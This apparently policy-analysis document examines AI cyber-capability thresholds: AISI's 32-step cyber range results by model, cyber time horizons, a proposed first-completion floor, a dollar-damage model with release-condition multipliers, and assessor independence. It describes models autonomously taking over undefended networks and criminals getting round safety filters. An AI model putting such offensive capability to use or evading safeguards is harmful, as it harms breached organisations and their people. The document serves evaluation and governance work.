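The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is a more demanding test. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute's ranges imitate small company networks that nobody is defending and that the attacker has already entered. The model must plan and carry out the rest of the attack. Anterola and colleagues describe the goal as taking over the network's domain, the system that controls its accounts and computers. They report that models have struggled most with moving between machines and getting data out.

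Testers score a run by how many steps the model finishes and by whether it finishes all of them. These two measures can change at very different rates. If a model had a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, independently of the others, it would complete all 32 steps 3% of the time. At 95% per step it would do so 19% of the time, and at 98% about half the time.

The result also depends on the token budget, which is 100 million tokens per run in the main tests. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase adds about the same amount of performance, and the testers saw no sign of this levelling off. AISI expects models, especially newer ones, to do better still with more than 100 million tokens.

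The range is easier than most real targets because it has no defenders, so a model can be noisy or try the same thing repeatedly without an administrator noticing and shutting it out. But real attackers can choose the weakest of thousands of companies and step in when the model gets stuck. The range also can't measure whether AI helps attackers break in, because the model starts inside the network. Breaking in is one of the two stages with the largest gains in SaferAI's ransomware model.

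### Results by model

The table combines the results that Anterola and colleagues collected with AISI's later figures. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each model's true completion rate, calculated from the number of runs.

| Model | Released | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (at 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
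| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 or 3 of 10 | 3–56% or 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 | 7–65%, then 26–88% |

For GPT-5.5, Anterola and colleagues took their figure of two completions from the system card, OpenAI's report on the model. AISI reported three in May 2026 without mentioning the other figure. The two figures may come from separate sets of runs, or AISI may have scored the same runs again. Three out of ten is the better figure to use because AISI built the range and was reporting its own tests. Chance could easily explain the difference. A model with a true rate of 25% would complete exactly two runs out of ten 28% of the time and exactly three 25% of the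 time.

Mythos Preview went from three completions to six because AISI received a newer version of the model. The average of 22 steps probably belongs to the older version, even though Anterola and colleagues list it beside the six completions. Ten runs averaging 22 steps would total 220, and six full runs account for 192 of those. The four failed runs would then have averaged only seven steps each, which is fewer than Opus 4.5 managed and hard to believe of a model that usually finished.

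Ten runs are also too few to rank the leading models with confidence. By Fisher's exact test, two models with the same completion rate would show a gap at least as wide as six completions to three about 37% of the time. They would show a gap at least as wide as six to two, which Anterola and colleagues call substantial, about 17% of the time.

Other test results also suggest that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. The newer version was the first model to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI also found that an earlier version succeeded 73% of the time on a separate set of expert-level hacking tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level.

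### Cyber time horizons

The Last Ones is a single attack, so it can't show how quickly models are improving across different kinds of hacking. To measure that, AISI estimates a cyber time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. Length here means the time a human expert would need. AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

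To get this figure, AISI assigns each task in a suite of self-contained hacking problems the time an expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. It then runs a model on the suite and calculates the task length at which the model should succeed 80% of the time. Each attempt is limited to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget on the range. The limit understates what models can do, but without it the newest ones succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

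In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Growing from 16 minutes to eight hours would take 39 months at the first rate and 23 months at the second.

Models then improved much faster than either rate. Mythos Preview, released about half a year after Sonnet 4.5, solved all six of the suite's tasks that take experts more than eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI doesn't know whether these two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

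The evidence on long tasks is thin because there are only six, AISI has few human timings for them, and the longest is 12 hours. The estimate of 4.7 months for earlier models is firmer, since leaving out any one model only moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's results on general software tasks.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports somewhat slower progress in another study. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models on tasks with the help of ten security professionals and found that the length of tasks models could solve had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could solve three-hour tasks half the time. At that rate, models would have reached METR's eight-hour tier about eight months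 later, around October 2026. On AISI's tasks, models passed eight hours in April or May, at a stricter level of reliability. A company that adopted METR's tier could therefore get a different result depending on whose tasks it used, unless the tier specified the tasks and a token budget.

AISI uses these horizons to help governments prepare, and it works with organisations such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses. AISI doesn't say how long a horizon is too long, and it warns in its post that the evidence can't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold. An eight-hour horizon becomes a limit only if somebody attaches consequences to it, as METR does in its template.

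### A floor at the first full completion

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a minimum threshold based on results from The Last Ones. It would apply to every company, though each could set a stricter one. A model would need enhanced safeguards once its rate of full completions was "distinguishable from zero" at 100 million tokens. Everyone would use the same harness, the software through which a model issues commands and sees the results, and would fix the number of runs in advance.

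They give three reasons for putting the floor there. No model before 2026 had finished the range, so the first completion marks a change in what models can do. A line between no completions and some is also harder to dispute than a line at 5%, which somebody would have to justify. Finally, they say OpenAI and AISI independently identified the first completions as a meaningful threshold. That overstates AISI's part, at least in the May post, which reports the completions without calling them a threshold.

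The team would keep the floor even if the paper's estimates of financial damage changed, because the floor doesn't rest on them. A company that reached it would still have to assess the risk and test its safeguards, because the floor alone wouldn't determine a release decision. The proposal doesn't specify which safeguards count as enhanced, so two companies that reached the floor could respond with very different measures.

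Outsiders can check a result on the range more easily than they can check a company's judgement that a model gives "meaningful" help. But Anterola and colleagues note that no independent team had replicated AISI's results. They also accept that nobody could enforce the floor yet, since no authority has the power to demand the necessary audits and impose penalties across companies.

### What the confidence bound adds

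The team uses a confidence bound so that the verdict doesn't depend on one lucky run. A model reaches the floor when the lower end of its Clopper–Pearson interval is above zero. This interval, also called an exact interval, is calculated directly from the probabilities of getting each number of successes. Its lower end is the true success rate at which the model would match or beat its observed score in 2.5% of repeated tests.

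For one success in ten runs, that rate is the *p* that solves

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> = 0.025,

which is about 0.25%. This is tiny, but it is above zero. The same is true of one success in 100 runs or 1,000, because a model with a true rate of exactly zero could never succeed at all. With no successes, the lower end is zero by definition. The rule is therefore identical to "at least one completion", and the bound adds nothing to it. One run can still decide the verdict.

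This does little harm when a model succeeds. It is hard to finish 32 dependent steps by accident, so one completion is good evidence of the ability unless the scoring was wrong or the model had seen the solution. But a model that would complete the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of scoring zero in ten runs (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60), and would then stay below the floor. Zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%, and it would take 72 failures in a row to bring that upper limit below 5%. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless list the rate as below 5% for the three models that scored zero at 100 million tokens.

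An attacker may not need a reliable model. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 attempts, provided that failed attempts don't alert the victim or that the attacker targets a new victim each time.

Choosing the number of runs also means, in effect, choosing a percentage, which the team wanted to avoid. With ten runs, a model has an even chance of reaching the floor if its true success rate is about 6.7%. With 100 runs, it has an even chance at only 0.7%. The proposal doesn't specify the number of runs. Fixing it in advance prevents a company from ending a test early while the results are in its favor, but the company can still register a small test.

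One fix would be to require the lower end of the interval to exceed some positive rate. If that rate were 5%, a model would need three completions in ten runs, since two give a lower end of 2.5% and three give 6.7%. GPT-5.5 would then fall short of the threshold by OpenAI's count but meet it by AISI's. This change would also make a capable model more likely to fall short of the threshold.

A more cautious fix would require the developer to show that the model can't do it. The safeguards would apply unless the *upper* end of the interval was below 5%, which requires at least 72 runs. This is the cautious treatment of uncertainty that Raman and colleagues describe, with the developer paying for the extra evidence. At 100 million tokens each, 72 runs would use up to 7.2 billion tokens. That is probably affordable for a company that trains frontier models, but perhaps not for an outside tester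 who pays for access.

Running the test more times wouldn't make up for too small a token budget. Anterola and colleagues make the budget part of the rule, so a company can't pass by testing with a smaller one. But an ordinary criminal may be able to afford 2026's generous budget a few years later, so somebody would have to keep raising it. The test also needs repeating when a company updates a model, as the two versions of Mythos Preview show.

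### The higher rungs

The first completion is only the lowest threshold in the proposal. Anterola and colleagues describe a scale that runs from helping with multi-step attacks, through finding vulnerabilities without human help, to breaking into hardened targets from beginning to end. They want a threshold at each transition because a model or system can reach one level without reaching the next.

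They think AI has already reached the level for finding vulnerabilities, at least in open-source software. TitanCA, a system that coordinates several AI agents, has found 203 confirmed zero-days in the open-source projects it monitors. This doesn't show that TitanCA could use any of them to take over a protected company network.

Models may also improve at finding flaws and at exploiting them at different speeds. The team cites an outside analysis which found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at developing exploits, but that its advantage at finding flaws on a fixed budget was less clear. The team therefore proposes tracking these abilities separately. For the middle rung, it suggests CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model must demonstrate real, documented vulnerabilities.

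These rungs are much less finished than the first, and none has a number that would trigger it. The team says the best success rate on the full CyberGym set is about 20%, but that figure comes from a 2025 study. OpenAI has reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset, using its own harness. The team reasonably excludes that result because the subset may be easier and no independent group produced it, but the large gap suggests the 20% figure may be out of date.

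It is also unclear where The Last Ones belongs on the scale. The proposal treats a full completion as the lowest rung, but later calls the same test the "end-to-end rung". The test can't provide evidence for the highest transition, which concerns hardened targets, because nobody defends the simulated network. Testing that transition requires a range that detects intruders and responds to them. AISI says it is building ranges with active defences.

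### A floor that leading models have passed

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had already finished the range when Anterola and colleagues published their proposal, so the floor couldn't give any warning about the most capable models. It also doesn't distinguish a model that completes the attack once in ten runs from one that completes it every time, although the second is far more useful to a criminal. Under METR's template, developers must always define at least one tier above what their models can already do, so a company with only this floor would not meet that requirement.

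The floor would still matter for companies further behind. Their models will probably reach it later, perhaps as open weights, and with a common floor those companies would know in advance when they need stronger safeguards. They couldn't argue that their rivals had made the ability normal, because the floor is fixed at zero completions and doesn't move with the best available model. The floor would also bind a leading company that has no cyber threshold of its own.

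Deciding what the leaders should do next requires harder tests, and few are left. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* makes this argument and proposes a replacement that gives models fixed goals on real systems, without planting flaws or telling them where to look. Irregular tests AI models and has an interest in promoting a new evaluation, but the near-perfect scores AISI reports on its longest tasks support the argument. Tests on real systems should also provide better evidence for the higher thresholds, though they may be harder to repeat once the software's makers fix the flaws that models find.

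Work on tests for METR's 40-hour tier has to start well before models reach it. Going from eight hours to 40 takes about 2.3 doublings, or 11 months at AISI's February rate, and the newest models improved faster than that. AISI's longest task is 12 hours, so its suite can't show whether a model has reached the tier. Timing ten experts on a single 40-hour challenge would take 400 hours of work, and a usable test needs many such challenges.

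## Thresholds expressed as expected damage

Anterola and colleagues estimate how much damage, in dollars a year, would follow if criminals everywhere could use a model. This estimate is separate from their test-based floor, because a cyber range can show whether a model can take over a network but not how much damage would result. They want to express differently worded thresholds, such as Google DeepMind's limit on added harm and OpenAI's limits on abilities, in one unit.

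The calculation divides the current cost of cybercrime among ten kinds of attack, estimates how much an AI model would add to each, and adjusts the result for who can use the model. The total cost comes from other researchers, and one success rate comes from The Last Ones. The team chose almost all the other values and offers them as illustrations until better ones are available from experts or measurements.

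### The $500 billion starting point

Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages* that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. To give companies and governments a baseline for setting thresholds, they reviewed 27 estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, and then built their own from three parts.

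The first part, about $200 billion, covers losses and repair costs for businesses and public bodies. It is based on a British government survey of 2,180 businesses, 43% of which had suffered a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16% had lost money, files or something else of value, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Averaged over all the businesses surveyed, that is about $726 each. The researchers multiply this by 3 to allow for other incidents, by 1.4 million British businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the British economy to the world's. The result is roughly $180 billion.

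The multiplier of 3 is a guess. Counting only the worst incident would give about $60 billion. An affected business suffers roughly 20 attacks a year, and assuming they were all equally costly would give about $1.2 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues think the true figure is closer to $60 billion, because one bad incident probably accounts for much of a year's losses.

Another $200 billion is money stolen from individuals. In 2020, a survey asked roughly 10,000 American adults about six kinds of cybercrime, and the average loss was $49 per adult. Bank and card fraud accounted for $38 of this, although only about 100 respondents (about 1%) had lost money to it. The $200 billion estimate adjusts the average loss for inflation and for crimes the survey left out, then scales the result to the world economy.

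This step seems to contain a mistake. In the table, the six crimes made up 14% of cybercrime against individuals in 2024, but the formula beneath it uses 30%, the share from an earlier year. Using 14% would raise individual losses to about $440 billion and the overall total to about $740 billion, which is still inside the interval.

The last $100 billion is spending on defence. Market researchers put annual cybersecurity spending at about $155 billion to $244 billion, and the GovAI team takes $200 billion as a midpoint. It counts only half of this because it assumes the other half pays for responding to attacks, which the business figure already includes.

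Losses reported to the FBI are far smaller. Its complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in 2024, and Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) gives $20.9 billion for 2025. Most of the complaints come from Americans, many victims never complain, and the figures mainly cover direct losses. If 10% of losses are reported and losses worldwide are proportional to GDP, with the world economy 3.8 times the size of the American one, the 2024 figure becomes 16.6 × 10 × 3.8 ≈ $631 billion. If 90% are reported, it becomes about $70 billion.

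Other estimates differ because they count different things. UNICRI's *Tracking the unseen* (2026), from a United Nations research institute, cites an estimate that scammers alone stole more than $442 billion worldwide in 2024–25. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) repeats the firm's prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025, which includes lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Lukosiute and her co-authors leave out most indirect costs of this kind because they are hard to measure. The damage attributed to AI rises in proportion to the starting total, so starting from $10.5 trillion would make the estimate of AI-related damage 21 times as large.

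### From attempts to dollars

For each kind of attack, expected harm is

*E*[*H*] = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a success. The effect of AI is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it, added up over all kinds of attack.

Phishing for passwords shows how this works. Anterola and colleagues start with 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each:

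80 million × 0.10 × $10,000 = $80 billion.

They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview leads to 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these succeed:

16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion.

The table gives the same calculation for all ten kinds of attack, assuming that anyone can use the model through the developer's service.

| Kind of attack | Attempts without AI | Success rate | Harm per success | Harm without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Their success rate | Added harm |
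|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80bn | 20% | 12% | $19.2bn |
| Common malware | 20 million | 10% | $20,000 | $40bn | 15% | 12% | $7.2bn |
| Email fraud against businesses | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | $85bn | 15% | 20% | $15.0bn |
| Ransomware, smaller companies | 500,000 | 20% | $550,000 | $55bn | 10% | 30% | $8.25bn |
| Ransomware or network takeover, large companies | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100bn | 10% | 60% | $12.0bn |
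| Data theft, large companies | 25,000 | 50% | $4 million | $50bn | 10% | 60% | $6.0bn |
| Zero-day attacks on hardened targets | 2,500 | 20% | $50 million | $25bn | 5% | 1% | $0.06bn |
| Attacks through suppliers | 700 | 10% | $500 million | $35bn | 5% | 1% | $0.18bn |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | $18bn | 2% | 0.2% | $0.01bn |
| National-scale compromise | 12 | 10% | $10 billion | $12bn | 2% | 0.1% | under $0.01bn |
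| Total | | | | $500bn | | | $67.9bn |

The added harm of $67.9 billion is about 14% of the starting total. The 60% success rate for attacks on large companies comes from Mythos Preview's six full completions in ten runs on The Last Ones. For GPT-5.5, which OpenAI rated High, the team uses two completions in ten runs and gets $55.9 billion. This figure applies to one model under one set of assumptions, and another model could meet OpenAI's definition of High with a different dollar value.

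The success rates in the bottom four rows are low because the team assumes that AI will draw less skilled people into difficult attacks and that most of them will fail. In every row, the added damage comes only from extra attempts. The 80 million phishing attempts that would have happened anyway still succeed 10% of the time, which assumes that existing criminals won't use the new model. If they all used it and also succeeded 12% of the time, phishing would cost 96 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $115.2 billion, an increase of $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. Doing the same for the first six rows would raise the total to about $164 billion. Not every criminal will adopt the model, but the team's formula for added harm allows for existing attacks becoming more successful, and its table leaves this out.

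The estimate of harm without AI also has problems. Anterola and colleagues chose the ten rows to add up to $500 billion, and they acknowledge that lowering one row means raising another. The bottom rows imply about six $3 billion infrastructure attacks a year, and a $10 billion attack, about as costly as NotPetya, roughly every ten months. The $500 billion also includes $100 billion of defence spending, spread across the rows as if it were damage from successful attacks. Leaving it out would lower every figure by a fifth.

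The starting total also includes some effects of AI, although the team treats it as a baseline without AI. The British survey is from 2025 and the spending figures are from 2024, when criminals could already use chatbots. The baseline may therefore already include some of the extra phishing that the calculation adds.

### Release-condition multipliers

The same model does different amounts of damage depending on who can use it. Anterola and colleagues account for this by multiplying the added harm by a number that represents exposure, with ordinary public access set at 1. They build the multiplier for each kind of attacker from five parts:

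multiplier = access × ability retained × throughput × detection failure + leakage.

The first part is how easily these attackers can get access. The next three are how much of the model's ability they can still use, how intensively they can use it, and how often monitoring misses them. Leakage presumably covers routes around these controls, such as stealing the model.

| Release condition | Multiplier, least skilled attackers | Multiplier, most skilled attackers | Added harm, $100bn baseline | Added harm, $500bn baseline | Added harm, $1tn baseline |
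|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | $27.2bn | $135.8bn | $271.6bn |
| Public access | 1 | 1 | $13.6bn | $67.9bn | $135.8bn |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 | $7.9bn | $39.3bn | $78.7bn |
| Vetted users | 0.001 | 0.09 | $0.06bn | $0.32bn | $0.63bn |
| Internal use | about 0 | about 0 | under $0.01bn | under $0.01bn | under $0.01bn |

Open weights get a multiplier of 2 because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The team assumes that vetting leaves an amateur with only 1% of the access that public release would give, while a state keeps almost full access because its agents can pose as legitimate customers. The multipliers of 0.001 for amateurs and 0.09 for states then imply that the other safeguards reduce exposure about tenfold in both cases.

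To find how strong the safeguards must be, the team divides the harm it would accept by the harm under public access. For a limit of $1 billion a year, that gives

$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 0.0147.

Exposure therefore has to fall to about 1.5% of what it would be under public access for a limit of $1 billion, and to about 0.7% for a limit of $500 million. These targets assume that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year. If it costs $100 billion, the target for the $1 billion limit is about 7%, and if it costs $1 trillion, the target is 0.7%.

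None of the multipliers has a source, as Anterola and colleagues stress. They call the multipliers audit targets and say the calculation doesn't show that any existing safeguards achieve them. An auditor would have to measure how many impostors pass identity checks, how often users get round the safeguards, and how well the developer protects its accounts and the model's weights. Some of that evidence may not be public.

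The result for vetted users depends heavily on the multiplier for amateurs. If it were 2.7% instead of 0.1%, and nothing else changed, the added harm would reach $1 billion. Criminals who bought or stole verified accounts might be enough to raise the multiplier that far.

Even good test results would be hard to convert into a multiplier. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 attempts at hacking challenges. If the attempts were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, and it would take about 245 blocked attempts in a row to bring that upper limit below 1.5%. Given the test result, a multiplier of about 0.6 for filtered public access could be much too high, though it might still be reasonable if determined criminals find a way round the filters and share it.

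### A line that every model crosses

An AI model that never completed the cyber range The Last Ones would still be far above the $1 billion line. The two rows for attacks on large companies would add nothing, but the other eight would total $49.9 billion under public access. Almost all of that comes from phishing, common malware, business email fraud and ransomware against smaller companies, and their values don't depend on the range.

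If *p* is the rate of full completions, the total under public access is

$49.9 billion + *p* × $30 billion.

The total stays between $49.9 billion and $79.9 billion however good the model is at taking over networks, so the $1 billion line can't distinguish models above the proposed floor from models below it. A company that used the line as a threshold would have to restrict not only Mythos Preview but also GPT-4o, which finished fewer than two of the 32 steps on average, unless it assumed that GPT-4o would cause much less phishing.

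Anterola and colleagues point out that commonplace attacks account for most of the total harm, and they don't claim that full completions do. The floor isn't based on the dollar figures, so errors in the calculation can't undermine it, but the calculation also does little to support it.

The calculation would separate models better if it counted only the two rows that depend on the range. Those rows would add $1 billion a year at a completion rate of 3.3%, which is close to the proposed floor. But a model with that rate would complete none of ten test runs about 71% of the time. A company would also need a separate threshold for phishing and fraud, based on tests of those abilities.

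### One incident or a year of crime

The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53, which counts damage from a single incident, whereas the calculation adds up a year of harm from millions of incidents. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this difference and use $1 billion as an order-of-magnitude reference for annual harm. They say that a model can exceed it without crossing the statutory threshold. But they also call it "the SB-53 benchmark" when they derive the 1.5% target, which makes the target look more like a legal requirement than it is.

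In the paper's own table, the risk from single incidents looks much less alarming than annual harm of 68 times the limit. Only infrastructure disruption and national-scale compromise cost more than $1 billion on average. AI adds 1.2 attempts a year to the first, each with a 0.2% chance of success, and 0.24 attempts a year to the second, each with a 0.1% chance. If every success cost the average amount, AI would cause an incident above $1 billion about once in 380 years. This estimate leaves out attacks through suppliers, some of which would also exceed $1 billion because costs vary.

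It may also be too reassuring. Together, the two rows contribute only about $10 million a year, whereas GovAI's worm study estimated that AI could add $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because that study assumed a model without safeguards. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page also lists a July 2026 study of catastrophic attacks on the US power grid. An attack of the size it considers would black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, making it about 10,000 times more disruptive than any grid cyberattack so far. Studies of single events like these fit the statutory line better than a total for ordinary crime does.

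Annual totals are still worth limiting. Lukosiute and her co-authors argue that companies may overlook harm that builds up through many small crimes, and they note that the European Union's code of practice doesn't require a single catastrophic event. But the level of the limit needs its own justification. They calculate that AI would have to increase cybercrime by only 0.2% to add $1 billion in damage a year, 2% to add $10 billion, and 20% to add $100 billion.

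If the limit were $100 billion, which is closer to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, public access would become acceptable at the central estimate of $67.9 billion in expected damage. Open weights, at $135.8 billion, would still exceed the limit. The calculation does not show which of the two limits is right.

### Two success rates for the same attack

Anterola and colleagues estimate the success rate for taking over a large company's network in two ways, and the results differ sevenfold. One is the 60% from The Last Ones. For the other, they multiply the chances of completing each stage of an attack:

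0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.084.

They describe the 60% and the 8.4% as estimates of the same quantity and leave the difference as an open question. They use only the 60% in the dollar total and treat the 8.4% as a placeholder, because its inputs come from SaferAI's model of ransomware, which has different bottlenecks. Varying the inputs for the two stages that matter most on the range, moving between machines and getting data out, gives estimates from about 5% to 12% in place of the 8.4%.

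Much of the difference may come from what the two figures measure. The stage probabilities match SaferAI's baseline for criminals with no useful AI, while the 60% is a very capable model's result. The stages also include breaking in, which the cyber range leaves out. Without that stage, the product of the probabilities rises to about 14%. Because the range is undefended, the 60% is probably too high for a well-run company.

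Using 8.4% instead of 60% would reduce the two large-company rows from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion, and the total to about $52.4 billion. The result at the $1 billion threshold would be the same. But 8.4% would conflict with the 50% success rate that the table assumes without AI, so the team can't settle the question just by choosing the lower figure.

### Benefits to defenders

The calculation omits any benefit from defenders' use of AI. This omission matters most for phishing, common malware, business email fraud and ransomware against smaller companies. These attacks contribute $49.65 billion, or 73%, of the added harm, and Anterola and colleagues believe AI defences are most mature against them. They call this their own judgement, without a measurement to support it.

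They test the omission by assuming that defenders cancel part of the added harm from these four kinds of attack.

| Share cancelled | Total added harm |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9bn |
| 25% | $55.5bn |
| 50% | $43.1bn |
| 75% | $30.7bn |
| All | $18.25bn |

Even if defenders cancel all of it, $18.25 billion remains, mostly from attacks on large companies. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the expected damage from public access would still exceed $1 billion unless AI also helped defenders against those attacks.

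This test is too narrow because it counts only the AI-added harm that defenders prevent. A model that finds flaws before criminals do could also prevent attacks that would have happened without AI. If defensive use reduced the original $500 billion in damage by 14%, it would offset the $67.9 billion that AI adds. For attacks on large companies alone, a 12% reduction in the original $150 billion would offset the $18 billion that AI adds. Nobody knows whether defenders will achieve reductions this large, but they are possible given the table's figures.

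Lukosiute and her co-authors likewise say that AI's net effect on cybercrime could be positive. They also expect the benefits to be uneven, so a favourable total could hide growing losses at hospitals, small businesses and government agencies. The multipliers can hide losses too, because they cover the harm that vetting prevents but not the protection that excluded defenders lose.

### What survives the checks

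Anterola and colleagues make a strong claim only about public access to a model like Mythos Preview, which they say adds more than $1 billion a year in gross harm. The added harm is $13.6 billion at the lower end of the range for the starting total and $135.8 billion at the upper end. It also stays above $1 billion under all their assumptions about defenders, and with the lower success rate for taking over networks. They are much less confident about vetted access. The harm it adds stays below $1 billion in all three cases in the table, but is within a factor of two of that figure at the upper end, and the multipliers for vetted access are guesses.

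None of these checks varies the assumed number of extra attacks. The team only warns that its figures could be too low, because an autonomous system might launch far more attacks than existing criminals could. The claim would also hold if the assumed increases in attempts were much too high. To bring the total below $1 billion, they would all have to be about 68 times smaller, so phishing would rise by 0.3% instead of 20%.

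Some evidence suggests that the real increase is larger. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarises a Consumer Federation of America report that put AI-enabled fraud in the United States at $6.3 billion in 2025. Many of those frauds would probably have happened without AI. But if even one dollar in 20 was lost only because of AI, and other countries had similar losses for the size of their economies, AI added about $1.2 billion in losses worldwide. The $6.3 billion is itself an estimate, and it covers all the AI tools that criminals used that year.

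The claim is therefore fairly safe, but it applies more to AI in general than to any particular model. A regulator couldn't use it to decide whether the next release is more dangerous than the last, and crime statistics wouldn't show this afterwards either. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% between 2024 and 2025, almost twice the 14% increase that the calculation attributes to a model like Mythos Preview, and they could have risen for many reasons.

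Lukosiute and her co-authors accept that totals like theirs are too uncertain to show the effect of AI or to set risk thresholds by themselves. They suggest choosing a representative set of crimes and watching each for signs of change, such as AI-written code in malware or scam operations that need fewer workers. A standing panel of security specialists, researchers and economists would then judge whether AI had increased the damage from a given crime by, for example, 20%.

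## How far independence makes a threshold credible

A standing panel like the one GovAI suggests would need members whom AI companies can't reward or punish for their verdicts. It would also need records of misuse and details of safeguards, which the companies hold. Anyone who works on thresholds from outside the companies has the same difficulty, because staying independent is easiest for people who know little about the companies' models.

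### Four kinds of independence

People call an assessor "independent" for at least four different reasons:

- It has no financial stake, so it earns the same whatever it concludes.
- It chooses its own test, including the tools, the number of runs and the pass mark.
- It has access to the model and its safeguards, so it doesn't have to take the developer's word.
- It can publish its findings without the developer's permission.

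An assessor can have some of these without the others. The table compares the main organisations behind the proposals, including the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'Intelligence Artificielle (CeSIA), the French non-profit that worked with Brown University on the damage estimate.

| Organisation | Financial stake | Choice of test | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | None apparent | Free | Published documents | Free |
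| SaferAI | Helped write G42's framework | Free, among public benchmarks | Published documents and scores | Free |
| CeSIA | None apparent | Free, but relies on other groups' tests | Published documents and scores | Free |
| GovAI | One author's spouse holds equity in an AI company | Free, mainly surveys and public data | Published documents and data | Free |
| METR | No company money, but free use of models | Its own tests, often within a scope agreed with the developer | Unreleased models and some internal records | From full company approval to narrow redactions |
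| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | None apparent; a government body | Its own cyber ranges | Unreleased models, but not always the final safeguards | Has published unfavourable results |

The first four organisations can publish freely partly because they hold few company secrets. METR and AISI learn much more, but they depend on developers for that information.

An organization can have a stake that isn't financial. CeSIA helps run the international campaign for AI red lines, so an estimate that showed little danger would be awkward for it. That is a reason to look closely at the assumptions behind its damage estimate, which are published for anyone to check, but it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

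The six organisations also depend on one another. The damage estimate by Anterola and colleagues takes its starting total from GovAI, its success rate from AISI's cyber range and some of its other probabilities from SaferAI. METR says AISI is one of its funders. If all six groups agreed on a threshold, their agreement would count as fewer than six separate opinions.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how incentives affect outside checks comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. A rule in force since 1996 required factories there with high pollution potential to hire and pay an auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator.

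The system already had rules against dishonesty. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate. But an audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

The experiment covered 473 factories. About half stayed in the old system, and the researchers randomly assigned the others to a new one with four changes:

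1. The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Factories in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

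In the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Auditors in the new system were 23 percentage points, or 80%, less likely to falsely report compliance. The factories also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports.

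Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time. Duflo and her co-authors compared each firm's reports under the two systems and still found the difference, so the new system hadn't simply attracted more honest firms. The same firms reported more truthfully when the factory didn't choose or pay them and somebody might repeat their measurements.

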